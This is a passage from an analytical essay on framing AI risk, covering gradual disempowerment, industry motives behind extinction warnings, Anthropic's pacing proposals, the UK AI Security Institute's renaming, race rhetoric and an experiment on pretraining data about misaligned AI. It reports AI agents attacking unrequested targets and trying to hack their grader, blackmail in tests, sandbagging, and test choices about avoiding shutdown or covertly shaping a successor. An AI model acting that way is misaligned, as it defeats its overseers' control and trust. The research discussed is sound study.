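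Ngo gave the writings of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a precedent. He considered many of them valuable corrections to Yudkowsky's views, which had dominated the field. But he thought the writings had also given people, especially inside AI companies, an excuse to do safety work that isn't even meant to apply to much more powerful systems.

Ngo gave the example of an article on the news site Vox about one of Christiano's scenarios. His impression was that both Christiano and Vox wanted to keep their distance from Yudkowsky. Christiano therefore played down elements such as robot armies, and Vox misread him and played them down further. Ngo was guessing about their motives, but whatever the motives, one writer's choice of emphasis can become a false belief among the next writer's readers. Writers can make this less likely by plainly stating the part their audience would rather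 leave out.

Ngo's other example was Sam Altman, who had defended racing towards AGI by appealing to the idea that a slow takeoff, in which AI improves gradually, is better than a fast one. Researchers had debated that idea as a question about safety.

Kulveit replied that Ngo's worry mostly didn't match his experience. He thought gradual disempowerment worked poorly as an excuse for doing routine work at an AI company. He had found that several groups within AI safety preferred not to think about it. Some followers of Yudkowsky felt it distracted people from the fear of dying very soon, and some people who trusted a particular company felt it distracted from helping that company win. Others would rather solve neat technical puzzles than think about who holds power.

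He also saw little effort to build a movement around the term. He and his co-authors often used the drier label "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", although "gradual disempowerment" would in many ways have been an easier brand.

Ngo had intended to avoid the term "gradual disempowerment" and describe his own work with phrases such as "understanding power". Kulveit objected that "understanding power" names an area of study, whereas gradual disempowerment is something that might happen. He argued that people who gave up the term would have to invent another or stop thinking about the process. Ngo agreed that avoiding the term altogether would go too far, but suggested using it only for the specific threat model, not as a label for a group of people and ideas. For a research field, he preferred a name like "empowering humans", since such a field could address both a sudden takeover and a gradual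 loss of influence.

Their accounts are compatible because Ngo expected the misuse to come later. He agreed that the people involved so far were mostly sincere and already worried about a takeover. In a few years, researchers could check his prediction by seeing how much new work on gradual disempowerment also deals with AI systems that resist being stopped.

Even then, someone who worries about gradual disempowerment but not a takeover isn't necessarily avoiding a hard claim. They may have studied the argument that AI systems will seek power and found it weak, as Thorstad did. They would be evading it only if they let others believe their work covered the whole danger. They can work on gradual disempowerment, much as Maria can campaign on jobs, as long as all of them are open about what they believe and what their remedies would leave undone.

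### Who gains from warnings about extinction

Critics of AI companies make a different accusation, that talk of extinction is good for business. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), by a member of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues this by contrasting AI executives with tobacco executives. In December 1953, American tobacco executives met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. On this account, AI executives use a new strategy of drawing attention to a future catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem smaller and makes the companies seem like the only ones who can control the technology.

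Kayser-Bril pointed out that some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 but didn't observe it themselves. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted a warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had supported. Moments later she praised voluntary rules designed by AI companies in the United States, and within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubted the executives had a secret plan and thought they had more likely noticed how well the message worked.

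The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction weakened the law, because companies have many other ways to influence legislation. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that such warnings distract the public from immediate harms, though they didn't test politicians. The warnings have also given the companies more work, since the EU's code of practice now treats loss of control as a systemic risk.

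*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, describes the threat of extinction as a story that the AI industry imposed. The industry has helped to spread it, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about the danger before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so those companies didn't invent it.

Companies can also profit from other framings. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how US technology companies began talking about a race with China to head off regulation. One example is Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. If companies can gain both from warning about AI and from urging the country to build it faster, we can't judge which advice is right by whether they gain from it.

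A speaker's interest affects how much their word is worth as evidence. Suppose an official initially puts the chance that a danger is real at 20 per cent. A company would warn about it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 30 per cent of the time if it weren't. After hearing the warning, the official should raise the estimate to about 43 per cent:

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 0.43

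Now suppose warnings are so profitable that the company would issue one 90 per cent of the time in either case. The official then learns nothing from the warning and should keep the estimate at 20 per cent. The company's interest is a reason to ignore its word and look for other evidence, but not a reason to lower the estimate.

In June 2026, Anthropic's report *When AI Builds Itself* warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, and called for a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Singapore Law Watch's opinion article *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break* called the company an unreliable messenger with a sobering message.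 It argued that a government-enforced pause would paralyse smaller firms but cement Anthropic's position, since the company already had its best models.

The timing of Anthropic's warning is suspicious but inconclusive, because a warning that its main product could become uncontrollable might also frighten investors away. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* concluded that Anthropic was right to warn people and had understated the danger. This supports the warning a little, since the Council doesn't sell AI models, but the article wasn't fully independent because it relied on Anthropic's own report for the speed of progress. Incidents that outsiders can investigate are better evidence than either the warning or the article.

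A company's interest is more useful for judging the remedy it proposes than for judging its warning. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) separates the two, arguing that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but that it should not be used as cover for entrenching US laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

### From danger to managed risk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that prompted the antitrust lawsuit, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar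 swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that AI companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would continue to train models but spend more time making them safe.

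Anthropic's proposals for legislation sounded different. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommended that governments require large developers to test their models for four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, report critical incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. The framework also set out ways for a government agency to block or deter the release of unsafe models. The duties for developers include no limit on how fast they may improve their models.

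*On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026) argued that this pattern is common in AI policy, where "danger is invoked and risk is administered". People who speak of danger ask what must never happen and whom to blame, which can justify emergency powers. People who speak of risk ask how likely something is and who should manage it, which leads to audits and reports.

Anthropic's proposals fit this description only for part of 2026. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined principles for a law.

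| Proposal in 2026 | Main measures | Limit on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| June, Anthropic's framework | Testing, disclosure, outside evaluation, penalties | None |
| September, Amodei's first essay | Embedded evaluators, common standards, international coordination | Companies agree on one, with government support |
| November, Amodei's second essay | Risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators | The law sets one |

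The remedy changed along with the vocabulary, but the new wording may not have caused the change. Amodei attributed his change of mind to events. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already written in its June warning that slowing down would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively. Yet the framework it published that month didn't include a limit on pace. The framework covers only what governments should do in the near term, so the company may have thought a limit was politically unachievable. By November, Amodei had included one in a proposed law alongside the tests and audits, which shows that a proposal framed as managing risk can also limit pace.

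But that language makes some dangers easy to miss. Parra-Orlandoni gives the example of banks before 2008, which each measured the risks on their own balance sheets while a larger risk grew in the connections between them. No regulator was responsible for monitoring it. The June framework likewise gives duties to each developer separately. All of them could pass their tests and file their reports on time while the race between them sped up.

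Talk of danger can also obscure details such as who would do the checking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and need government enforcement. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors only because the law requires it. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, and one who earns as much as they do will probably depend on the same investors.

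Anthropic's framework answers part of this objection. It would make evaluation compulsory, and it suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, making them wait before joining a developer, and assigning them at random in high-stakes cases. Karpf also wrote that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, which is hard to reconcile with the statement on Anthropic's policy page that the industry alone should not govern AI. But a company can ask for regulation and still prefer rules that suit it, and Karpf is right that Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require of others.

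In the second essay, Amodei also rejected the framing of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, and that good choices could make it very small. If so, careful companies should keep building. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but it would look much better if a large risk would remain however careful the companies were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without trying to argue for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

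Anthropic's documents on China raise the concern about rivalry. On its policy page, Anthropic supports strict export controls on advanced chips and a lasting lead for democracies. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that cooperation with China on safety is most likely if the United States has defended its advantage in computing power. That argument makes keeping a lead consistent with seeking cooperation, but it relies on the kind of plan that Rendall and his co-authors rejected, in which a country builds a lead first and uses it for safety later.

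Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. This framing may help win over companies and politicians, but it leaves open how much of either he would give up for safety. A legislator could find out by asking whether Anthropic would still support a speed limit that allowed its competitors to catch up.

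## Choosing a framing for its effects on alliances and on the risk itself

On the strategic view of framing, people should adopt whichever framing leads to the best results, even if others describe the danger just as well. Cautious supporters of this view would use results only to choose between framings that are about equally accurate, while bolder ones would accept a less accurate framing if it did enough good.

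The choice of framing can change a safety institute's own work even if it doesn't change any outsider's mind. An institute that describes the danger as loss of control may hire people who study ordinary software faults, while one that describes it as power-seeking AI may never consider hiring them.

A framing can also persuade people and still do harm. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." A campaigner could raise money for AI safety that way, but spreading fear of a Chinese lead could also speed up the race that the money was meant to make safer.

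### One framing for people with opposite fears

Ngo's strategic reason for proposing the term "misaligned coalition" was to keep AI safety from dividing into two opposing camps. The term covers any group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. He expected some people to fear small groups, such as terrorists, and so worry about AI becoming too decentralised, and others to fear large groups, such as governments, and so worry about it becoming too centralised. In what he called his "story", Democrats lean towards the first fear and Republicans towards the second. He wanted a framing that would lead people to take both fears seriously.

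Suppose a parliament of 100 members needs 51 votes to pass a law. Of its members, 35 mainly fear terrorists, 30 mainly fear powerful governments and companies, and the rest aren't interested. A bill that lets only a few licensed companies build powerful AI gets the first group's 35 votes and alarms the second. A bill to spread powerful AI more widely gets the second group's 30 votes and alarms the first. But both groups might support a bill that makes developers test their models for hidden triggers, since either a terrorist or a government could plant one, and their combined 65 votes would be enough to pass it.

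The shared framing works here because neither group can win alone and there is something useful they both want. It doesn't settle whether companies should release open models, which may matter more than the tests. If the parliament had to vote on that next, the alliance would probably break up.

The two sides may disagree even about the technical work that Ngo expected them to share. Someone who fears terrorists may welcome a single system that monitors both users and AI agents, but someone who fears the government may not want such a system to record what everyone asks an AI to do.

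The framing also leaves out information that people need to decide how to respond. Someone warned that a misaligned coalition has broken into a data centre wouldn't know whether to call the police, prepare for an attack by another state or shut down a model. Ngo said that he had no clear classification of such coalitions beyond their scale. A group that adopted his term could recover much of the lost precision by also recording how large each coalition is and whether humans or AI systems lead it.

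Ngo offered no evidence that the parties divide in this way. Roniger's experiment suggests another possible division, because the Republicans in it were more worried about AI but less keen on regulation. If distrust of regulators is the main obstacle, a framing that covers both small and large groups may not remove it.

### What changed when the UK institute changed its name

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The renaming is a useful case because the institute published its plans both before and after.

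*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set four priorities for the institute's tests: capabilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included biased output and discrimination. The paper also stated that both safety and security were in scope, so security was already a concern before 2025.

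The AI Safety Institute (2024) ran its own test for bias by asking a language model for career advice for an imaginary teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when the teenager had affluent parents, but only 13 per cent of the time when the parents were less affluent. In the second case, it usually suggested becoming a historian.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work wouldn't change. Ten days later, he told Parliament that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed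 on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

| Area | Before the new name | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A stated priority, with at least one original test | Not a focus, and left to other government programmes |
| Crime | Part of the work on misuse, especially cyberattacks | A separate team working with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | Tests of deception, self-copying and other abilities | Similar tests, plus research on alignment and control |
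| Other effects on society | Manipulation, psychological effects, trust in institutions | Manipulation, emotional attachment, overreliance on AI, disruption of the labour market |

Dropping bias from the remit was a real loss, so Kyle's account of continuity was too simple. But bias had never dominated the institute's work. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* listed five targets for the institute's tests, four of which were cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents and safeguards.

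The new name didn't necessarily cause any of these changes. A minister can drop a topic or create a team without renaming anything. Kyle (2025) also told a parliamentary committee that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed, an order that concerned its work rather than its name. Other policies changed at about the same time. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* noted that Britain and the United States had declined to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris that month. The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on the day of the renaming, but a different unit arranged it, and it mainly concerned public services and economic growth.

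AI Now, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the AI Security Institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. Kyle's letter to the committee described the collaboration in the present tense, which suggests that at least some of it was already under way and that the new name may only have drawn attention to it.

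The AI Security Institute kept working on loss of control after its name changed. People worried about AI systems themselves had reason to fear otherwise, because the word "security" brings to mind human attackers and might have led the institute to concentrate on hackers. *Our Research Agenda*, which the institute published in May 2025, included work on whether AI systems could copy themselves across the internet, hide their abilities during tests or get around human control. Its alignment team wrote in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* that no known technical safeguard was reliable beyond AGI. In February 2026 the institute announced funding for 60 alignment projects as part of a £27 million programme.

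The AI Security Institute describes some of this work in the language of its new name. *Our priority research areas* invites research on preventing AI systems from doing things that threaten "our collective security". Without a similar institute that kept its name, we can't tell whether the word "security" protected alignment research by making it sound like a normal job for a government. The research might have grown just as much under the old name, because AI systems were becoming more capable and the same technical staff were studying them.

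According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the prime minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services. This will make the comparison even harder, because any shift in the institute's priorities now is more likely to come from the new department than from the name.

### How talk of a race could start one

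A name affects the people who work under it, and describing AI development as a rivalry can also affect the rival. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of the story that one is under way. They warned that these risks could include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also considered other ways to describe the rush to develop AI that could encourage collaboration.

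Talk can help to start a race if each country would hold back as long as it expected the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, called this a trust dilemma and argued that superintelligence presents one. The case against racing used an example with this structure: a country gets 3 points if neither side races, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If *q* is the probability that the rival will race, the expected scores are:

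Holding back = 3 × (1 − *q*)

Racing = 2 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 2 − *q*

Holding back is better when *q*, the chance that the rival races, is below 50 per cent. If leaders put it at 40 per cent, they expect 1.8 points from holding back and 1.6 from racing, so they hold back. Suppose a politician in the rival country then gives a speech about winning the AI race, and the leaders raise their estimate to 60 per cent. Holding back is now worth 1.2 points and racing 1.4, so they race. The rival sees this and has reason to race too, even if the speech was only meant to win votes at home.

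In a prisoner's dilemma, the speech would not change the choice, so the argument that talk of a race is self-fulfilling is strongest if Katzke and Futerman are right that the payoffs form a trust dilemma. Speeches about lasting world dominance could also turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma in leaders' minds, by convincing them that racing alone is worth 4 points rather than 2.

Race talk can also weaken safety rules at home, even if no other country responds to it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and companies use the race to argue against regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, for example, he argued that the United States should beat China through innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. According to Transformer, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned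 that it would let China take the lead.

It is much less clear whether the talk has changed China's behaviour. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a later paper in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West. Transformer pointed out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only cautiously. Rendall and colleagues added that China might still feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

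These sources are less independent than they look. Rendall and colleagues also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the Transformer article draws on a paper its author was writing with him. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees with them. He described two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) had already argued that a race had long existed in practice, though it also urged people to stop thinking in terms of rival groups. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted in their original paper that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious goals.

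The best direct example of feedback is a single remark at a conference. Sacks was attending the conference, in Shanghai, when the Trump administration released an AI plan in the summer of 2025. The plan opened by declaring the United States to be in a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant pointed out that it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark shows how American rhetoric could weaken the case for caution in China, but not that it changed Chinese policy.

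The effects of race rhetoric are also hard to separate from those of the policies that accompany it. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, which would have given Chinese leaders a reason to respond even if no American had mentioned a race. To test the argument, researchers could compare Chinese budgets and plans after prominent American speeches about the race with those after new export controls. If changes followed only the controls, the race framing would matter mainly as a way of winning support for the controls.

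This is a problem for anyone who uses the selection framing, since it is hard to warn people about a race without saying that there is one. If the race is real, keeping quiet would be a mistake. It is better to say specifically who is racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thinks there is a race to AGI, but mainly between American companies. That description suggests regulating those companies, and it gives Beijing less reason to expect an attack on its position.

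### Whether text about misaligned AI makes AI misaligned

Descriptions of AI can reach AI systems too, because developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes novels about murderous robots and essays about deceptive machines. If a model learns from this text how an AI assistant usually behaves, it might behave that way itself. Warnings about power-seeking AI could then make it slightly more likely.

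Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four small language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and differed only in what they read about AI:

- The baseline model read ordinary text, including whatever it contained about AI.
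- For the filtered model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI.
- A third model read ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly.
- A fourth read ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems faced similar situations and behaved well.

The invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text and took many forms, including news articles, research papers and science fiction.

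The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. In each, an AI assistant had to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help it gain resources, avoid shutdown or pursue some other goal. In one question, the assistant was designing its successor and could either give it the goals the developers had specified or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the invented documents described similar situations. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents hadn't covered.

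| Model | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples raised the rate by six percentage points on questions that matched the documents, but did not raise it on other questions. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which also appeared on questions that didn't match the documents.

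The next stage of training also complicates the idea of a self-fulfilling warning. Tice and colleagues trained all four models in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the model that had read the extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline model. Perhaps a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. The harm did last in other versions of the experiment, where the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training. The model that had read the good examples kept its advantage over the baseline. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline.

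These results give writers little reason to stop discussing misaligned AI. A 10,000-token essay would be one 50-millionth of the 500 billion tokens in the main training stage, while the researchers added the equivalent of half a million such essays. Many of their good examples described an AI system that considered doing something harmful and decided against it, so the helpful text was itself partly about misalignment. Removing discussion of AI also worked less well than adding good examples, and developers can add those examples without asking anyone to write differently.

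The experiments also have limits. The models were far smaller than leading ones, and the researchers trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The questions offered two choices and measured what a model picked, not what it would do with real tools over a long task. The further training left out methods that leading developers now use, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Good examples also did not prevent a known problem in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general.

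Anthropic found that stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail in its tests. This makes the main result more believable because the tests involved larger models. But both findings support using a particular kind of training data, and neither shows that a more cheerful public debate would produce safer AI.

### Whether a group can keep its own beliefs accurate

A group that chooses a framing for its effects has to predict those effects, which requires knowing how ministers will interpret the word "security", how the Chinese government will interpret a speech, and which dangers are most serious. The main objection to the strategic view is that a group that repeats a framing because it is useful may come to believe it, and then make worse predictions.

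The earlier example of open models, in which a release helps only if states are much more dangerous than terrorists, shows the harm this could do. Suppose states are much more dangerous, but a group finds that talking about terrorists wins more allies. After several years its own staff believe the two dangers are equal, so they campaign against the release, thinking this will make the world safer. If they succeed, the world will be worse off.

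There is little direct evidence that this happens to groups concerned with AI risk, though the race story is a suggestive example. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. By 2026, according to Transformer, many of the most influential people in Silicon Valley and Washington assumed that the race was real. But they may not be the people who promoted the story, and some of those who promoted it probably believed it from the start.

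Official language can also mislead a group's own members about its past work. A new employee of the AI Security Institute who relied on Kyle's statement to Parliament wouldn't learn that bias was once a stated priority of the institute. That matters if the employee later has to judge what the change of remit achieved.

A strategist can reply that a group can analyze the risk frankly in private and use different language in public, as lawyers do when they argue a company's case in court but tell the company privately that it will probably lose. This seems workable for a small group over a short campaign.

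Keeping a private analysis that differs from the public message becomes harder as people leave. Suppose 20 people know the private analysis, a quarter of the staff leave each year, and the group replaces them with people attracted by its public message. After five years, only about five of the original 20 remain. The group can brief each newcomer, but newcomers may not want to hear that the reason they joined isn't the group's main one. Secrecy also keeps out critics who could find mistakes in the analysis, and the group has a separate duty not to mislead its supporters.

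Using one framing in public and another to guide research is safer if the group publishes both. The AI Security Institute's name suggests hackers and criminals, but its public research agenda also covers AI systems escaping human control. Outsiders can criticise that agenda, and new staff can learn from it. Ngo's alliance could similarly use one broad term in public while publishing separate estimates of the danger from small groups, large groups and AI systems acting on their own.

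Publishing predictions before adopting a framing would also help. A group could predict, for example, that members of both parties will support a law on testing within two years, then ask someone who had no part in choosing the framing to check whether they did.

A cautious strategist can do all of this, because their public framing and published analysis agree even though they emphasise different things. Someone who adopts a framing they think is less accurate has a harder choice. If they publish their real analysis, opponents can quote it against them and the framing may stop working. If they keep it private, they lose much of the outside criticism that could show them whether the framing is working.
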